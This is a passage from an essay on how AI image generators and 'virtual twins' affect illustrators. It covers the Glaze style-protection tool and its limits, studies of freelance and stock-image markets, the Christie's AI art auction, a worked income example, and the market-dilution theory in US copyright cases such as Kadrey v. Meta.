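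Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the work of 195 historical painters and four working artists, who each lent 26 to 34 pictures that had never been public. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each artist's work, with and without Glaze. They showed other artists four originals beside four imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. For the working artists, 94.3% of ratings were "successful" or "very successful" with Glaze, and 4.6% without it. When only a quarter of the pictures were glazed, the figure was 87.2%. Glaze also worked against a commercial service that trained models on uploaded pictures.

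The judges came from artists' professional networks, and many of them badly wanted such a tool to work. But they gave the unprotected pictures very low ratings, so they weren't simply being generous. A bigger limitation is that a rating of "successful" could mean either that the imitation was in another style or that it was a bad picture. An artist might be content with either, although Mengert's worry about weak imitations circulating under her name would apply to the bad pictures.

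Of the 1,156 artists in the main survey, more than 92% were willing to post pictures with the normal amount of change, and nearly a third would have accepted four times as much, which is plainly visible. By March 2024, people had downloaded the program more than 2.3 million times, according to VentureBeat.

The Glaze Project calls Glaze "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and says that it does little for styles the base model has already learned, which include those of many famous artists. Glaze also can't protect pictures that people downloaded before the artist started using it, and about 20 of those are enough to train a model to mimic the artist's style.

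In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr tested Glaze and similar tools and found that determined imitators could get around them. The Glaze team confirmed some of the results and released a stronger version, but rejected what it took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes defeat them, and said artists understand that this is "an ongoing battle" and will update their pictures as new versions appear.

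The comparison with virus scanners is only partly convincing. An updated scanner protects the whole computer from then on, but an updated version of Glaze protects only pictures the artist posts afterwards. She can replace the file on her website, but not the copies strangers have already saved. Still, most people who make virtual twins are hobbyists with little patience, and Glaze may well lead some of them to choose an artist whose work is easier to copy. Using it takes a few minutes per picture and leaves the artist no worse off, as long as she doesn't post work she would otherwise have kept offline.

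Keeping work offline is the surest way for artists to refuse, but also the most damaging to their careers. In the Chicago survey, over 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had already posted less or taken work down because of AI, or expected to. More than half of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

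## What imitation does to artists' income and prices

An artist who takes her pictures offline gives up some customers to avoid losing others to AI imitations of her work. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what she sells.

### What buyers pay for

Most illustrators sell new pictures to order. A publisher commissioning a book cover might want a dragon in a particular style by a set date, and a virtual twin can produce something close to that. The publisher loses the illustrator's judgement but can have fifty attempts for almost nothing.

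Stock libraries and online marketplaces sell pictures that already exist. Someone who needs a photograph of a couple cooking searches for those words and seldom checks who took it. A general model can replace the photograph without imitating any particular artist, so a twin of one artist has little effect on this market.

A collector who buys an original work with proof of authorship is paying mainly because a particular person made it, and a twin can't supply that however good its pictures are. GANksy's pictures sold for a tiny fraction of the price of a real Banksy, while David Salle could base exhibitions on a model of his own work because buyers were still getting work by Salle. The economist Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, credible evidence of its origin becomes economically important.

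Some people who commission pictures also care whether a person drew them. A fan who pays for a portrait of her favourite character may care, while an art director who needs forty icons probably doesn't. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studies how online commission communities judge suspicions that an artist used AI, and its title suggests one test, which is to have the artist draw live.

### Commissions

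Freelance websites give the best evidence on commissioned work because they record what clients ask for. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a 17% fall in job postings for image creation due to generative AI. One study it covers, by Hui and colleagues in 2024, found that image generators reduced both employment and earnings for freelancers in artistic jobs, including highly rated freelancers. Another study it covers, by Teutloff and colleagues in 2025, found that among kinds of work AI can do instead of a person, such as writing and translation, short jobs declined most, and many illustration commissions are also short.

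Income may not fall by the same 17% as postings. If prices also dropped by 10%, for example, total spending would fall to about 75% of what it was (0.83 × 0.90).

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied prices on a Chinese website for art commissions. A powerful model for anime pictures had leaked onto the internet without warning, so artists and clients had no time to adjust beforehand, and the researchers could treat the leak as a natural experiment. They found that average prices fell by 64%, while the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue by 56%. (These figures can't all describe the same set of orders. Multiplying 0.36 by 2.21 gives about 0.80, which would be a fall in revenue, so they are presumably separate averages.)

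This benefits the website and artists who can work much faster with AI. But an illustrator who still needs a week for each piece loses income, because she can't take the extra orders and earns about a third as much per picture. However, the study covers only one website and one kind of picture, soon after a sudden shock.

Surveys support the more pessimistic reading. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. The artists reported overwhelmingly negative effects on their workplaces, including fewer job opportunities and more stress, and some felt pressure from clients or bosses to use AI. Verification excludes hobbyists but doesn't remove the self-selection that weakened the photographers' survey.

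### Stock pictures

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large marketplace for stock images. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them, but it kept some of its markets closed to AI. This let Goldberg and Lam compare the two kinds of market before and after the change, a method called difference-in-differences.

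Suppose that artists upload 1,000 pictures a month without AI in each kind of market. After the change they upload 850 where the marketplace allows AI and 950 where it doesn't. The estimated effect is

$$(850 - 1{,}000) - (950 - 1{,}000) = -100$$

or a 10% fall. These numbers are invented, but they show why the closed markets are useful: they remove the 50 pictures that would have disappeared anyway. The method can exaggerate the effect if artists respond by moving to the closed markets, which would raise the 950.

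Goldberg and Lam found that AI pictures replaced other pictures and reduced the production of non-AI work. Sales, quality and variety increased, so most buyers probably gained. They also found some evidence that clear labels can keep poor AI pictures from ruining the market.

The libraries can also earn money by licensing content for AI. According to Kaptur's *A Market on the Brink*, a trade blog article, Shutterstock earned $104 million this way in 2024, about 11% of its $935.3 million revenue. Getty's revenue from creative pictures fell by 4.5% that year. Neither company blamed AI for lost sales, and one year of accounts isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from other influences on advertising budgets.

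These studies all measure the effect of cheap pictures in general, not the effect of imitating a particular artist. A twin may well harm its subject more, because it competes for the clients who already like her work.

### Christie's sells AI art

Christie's ran an online auction called *Augmented Intelligence* from 20 February to 5 March 2025, the first sale devoted to AI art at a major auction house. On 8 February, opponents posted an open letter asking Christie's to cancel it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie's Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction*, the letter accused AI companies of the "mass theft of human artists' work". Almost 6,500 people eventually signed it, including Karla Ortiz and Kelly McKernan, two of the artists suing Stability AI.

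Some artists in the sale answered their critics. Refik Anadol, who makes large moving images from collections of data, said that most artists in the sale used their own datasets and models. Mat Dryhurst, who works with Holly Herndon, said that using any model to make art is legal. He resented critics for targeting artists in a debate he thought should be about companies and government policy.

Anadol's answer is sound for the works it covers. It would also be odd to accuse Harold Cohen, whose work was in the sale, of training on stolen pictures, since he began writing drawing programs decades before anyone could scrape the web. But the letter objected to many of the works, not all, and an artist who used a general model could not give Anadol's answer. Dryhurst is right that companies deserve most of the blame, though artists have often been held responsible for the materials they use.

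The protest did not visibly hurt the sale. Brady (2025) reports in *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000* that 28 of the 34 lots sold. According to Artdaily's *Augmented Intelligence totals $728,784 at Christie's*, the total exceeded the estimate, and 37% of registrants were new to Christie's. Ocula adds that nearly half the bidders were millennials or younger.

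Anadol's *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A* sold for $277,200 and a work by Herndon and Dryhurst for $94,500. Together, these two lots by well-known artists brought in just over half of the auction's total. Buyers evidently pay for AI art when they know whose it is. These sales are very little evidence of whether they would pay for a machine-made imitation of another artist, and no evidence of what happens to illustrators' commissions.

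### Does imitation make an artist famous?

Greg Rutkowski hoped early on that prompts using his name would bring him a new audience. That was reasonable, since pop songs and paintings often become more valuable as more people imitate them.

Many people typed artists' names into their prompts. *Stylebreeder* (2024), a study of prompts on the image website Artbreeder, counted 812,355 mentions of the painter Tom Bagshaw, 547,422 of Stanley "Artgerm" Lau and 521,464 of Rutkowski. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* found that requests for an artist's style mostly named men in all three of its collections of prompts.

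No published study seems to isolate how an artist's income changes when their name becomes popular in prompts. An economist would need to compare artists like Bagshaw with equally successful artists whose names few people used. The release of Stable Diffusion 2 offered a possible natural experiment, because Rutkowski's name suddenly stopped working in it. His commissions might have recovered a little afterwards if imitation had been reducing them, or dropped if it had been advertising his work. The experiment would be messy, because people could keep using the old version.

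Without such a study, the plausibility of the claim about fame depends on what the artist sells. Artists who sell originals, such as Banksy and Salle, can make money from attention because admirers who want an original have to come to them. A commissioned illustrator benefits only if people learn her name, find her own pictures and then hire her instead of using the model they found her through. Rutkowski reported that searches for his name were bringing up more AI pictures than his own paintings, so the second step was already failing.

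There is better evidence that illustrators lose commissions, but it concerns AI in general. Imitation probably costs most illustrators more than it earns them, and a few famous artists probably lose little or even gain, though nobody has measured either effect.

*What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* suggests that commercial image generators could pay artists according to how often their names appear in prompts, as music streaming services pay for plays. At a penny per mention, the Artbreeder prompts would have earned Bagshaw £8,124 and Guweiz, the eighteenth and last artist on *Stylebreeder*'s list, £995. An artist whose name had as little effect on the model as Hollie Mengert's then did would have earned almost nothing.

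### One illustrator's year

Suppose that an illustrator completes 40 commissions a year at £600 each and earns £24,000. A model of her style then appears, and a share *s* of the commissions goes to the model instead. If she licenses the model and receives a fee *f* for each of *n* pictures people make with it, her income is

$$Y = 24{,}000\,(1 - s) + f n$$

Dividing the lost income by the fee gives the number of pictures she needs to break even:

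| Share of commissions lost | Income from the rest | Pictures needed at £2 each | Pictures needed at £20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £21,600 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 30% | £16,800 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 50% | £12,000 | 6,000 | 600 |

In the middle row, twelve clients have left. If each of them makes five pictures with the licensed model at £20 apiece, she receives 60 × £20 = £1,200, and her income is £18,000, a quarter less than before. To make up the difference, she would need another 300 paid pictures from people who would never have commissioned her.

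There may be such people. Plenty of readers would pay £20 for a picture of their dog in the style of a favourite children's book but would never have paid £600. She would also get back the time the twelve commissions took. But the 28 remaining clients may now use the cheaper alternative to bargain. If they pay only £540 each, she loses another £1,680.

If someone makes the model without her permission, *f* is zero, and she is left with only the second column. A free copy would also limit what she could charge for a licensed model. Licensing therefore works best if she can stop the unlicensed version, or if her customers care enough about her to pay anyway.

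A share of a general blanket licence barely affects the calculation. The £100 a year in the earlier example would replace one sixth of the fee for one commission.

### Market dilution

American courts could consider these losses under the fourth fair use factor, market effect. Judges have usually asked whether a new work substitutes for the original, as a pirated print does. Under the broader theory of market dilution, they would also consider harm from a large number of AI works that compete with the original, even if none of them copies it.

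The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in its May 2025 report on AI training. It acknowledged that it was in "uncharted territory", but thought that AI systems could produce so much work so quickly that they would dilute the markets for works like those they trained on. The Office also recognised that pictures in a similar style can harm an artist's market. This makes style legally relevant only when a court is deciding whether to excuse copying, and doesn't make it anyone's property.

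Judge Vince Chhabria developed the theory the following month in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Chhabria thought that dilution would often decide such cases. He reasoned that copyright exists to give people a reason to create, and that a model lets one person produce countless competing works with little time or effort. In his view, it is hard to call training on books fair if it takes away the income that made writing them worthwhile.

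He expected some authors to suffer more than others. Readers would still buy a famous novelist's books, but a flood of AI novels might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. A virtual twin changes this prediction because it competes for customers who want one particular artist's work. It would put at risk even an established illustrator whose loyal following would protect them from a general flood of AI images.

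Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that training might lead to an "explosion of competing works" but held that this was not the kind of displacement that concerns copyright law. In the same article, the law professor Edward Lee objects that the theory treats everything an AI generator produces as diluting every work it was trained on. The law firm Troutman (2025) adds that Chhabria relied on a policy argument about new technology rather than on precedent.

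Lee's objection is strong against applying dilution to general models. If a model trained on five billion pictures dilutes the market for all of them, almost any training would count as harm. The objection is much weaker for a model trained on thirty pictures by one illustrator, because the market at risk is clearly that illustrator's.

A twin's maker has a different defence, though, because the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work" and an illustrator's next commission is for a picture that doesn't exist yet. The maker could say that sales of the thirty copied pictures haven't fallen. The illustrator could answer that clients also license existing pictures, and that the statute also mentions "value", which for her portfolio lies partly in the commissions it brings in. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

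### What an artist would have to prove

Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had hardly argued dilution. They had not raised it in their complaint and had no expert on it, while Meta had sales data, according to Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). The lawyers Winters and Mechling (2025) explain that any "meaningful evidence" would have been enough for the claim to proceed.

The illustrator who lost twelve commissions could not prove from her accounts alone that the twin caused the loss, since commissions fall for many reasons. She would have to show that people use the model for the kind of picture she sells, ideally by naming clients who do. She would also have to compare her losses with those of similar illustrators who have no twin. If her commissions fell by 30% and theirs fell by 20%, the twin would plausibly account for the remaining 10 percentage points, which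 is four commissions, or £2,400.

Finally, she would have to connect the loss to the copying. Chhabria wanted to know how the threat to the authors' market compared with the threat they would face if developers could not copy their books. That comparison may weaken her case against a general model, because *Opt-In Art* showed that a model can learn to draw from photographs, so cheap pictures would exist without any illustrator's work. It favours her if the model is a twin, which could not exist without her pictures.

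Researchers now have some evidence of this kind for books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines self-published genre titles on Amazon and finds that an influx of books with substantial AI content reduced sales of human-written ones. Readers may have benefited from lower prices and more choice, so the overall effect on welfare is unclear. But fair use cases depend on harm to the market for the copied work, and an author could cite this study in court. Illustrators have no equally direct evidence about pictures that imitate their style.

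No court seems to have ruled for a copyright owner on dilution since *Kadrey*. The Third Circuit did not need the theory to rule against Ross Intelligence, because Ross was trying to replace Westlaw directly. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, notes that Ross advertised itself against Westlaw and that some law firms switched. An illustrator who can name a publisher that switched from her to a twin might do better to argue substitution too, with dilution as a secondary argument.

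The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outsiders. Of these, 29 support the copyright owners, 19 support the companies and 8 support neither. At least 44 discuss dilution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, copyright gives its author no right to keep those books off the market. The Association of American Publishers replies that the competing books are "built on the backs of their own works".

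Both are partly right. Copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition, but the romances in the first argument come from a model trained on copied novels, and the dispute is over whether that copying was lawful.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government also filed a brief backing fair use. Its own Copyright Office had endorsed dilution about a year and a half earlier. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Midjourney and Runway, both defendants in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, supported OpenAI too. The OpenAI case concerns text, but it matters to both companies because Judge Orrick in San Francisco will have to consider the same factor, though Stein's ruling would not bind him. The artists can use the first expert reports in *Andersen* to supply the market evidence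 that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked.
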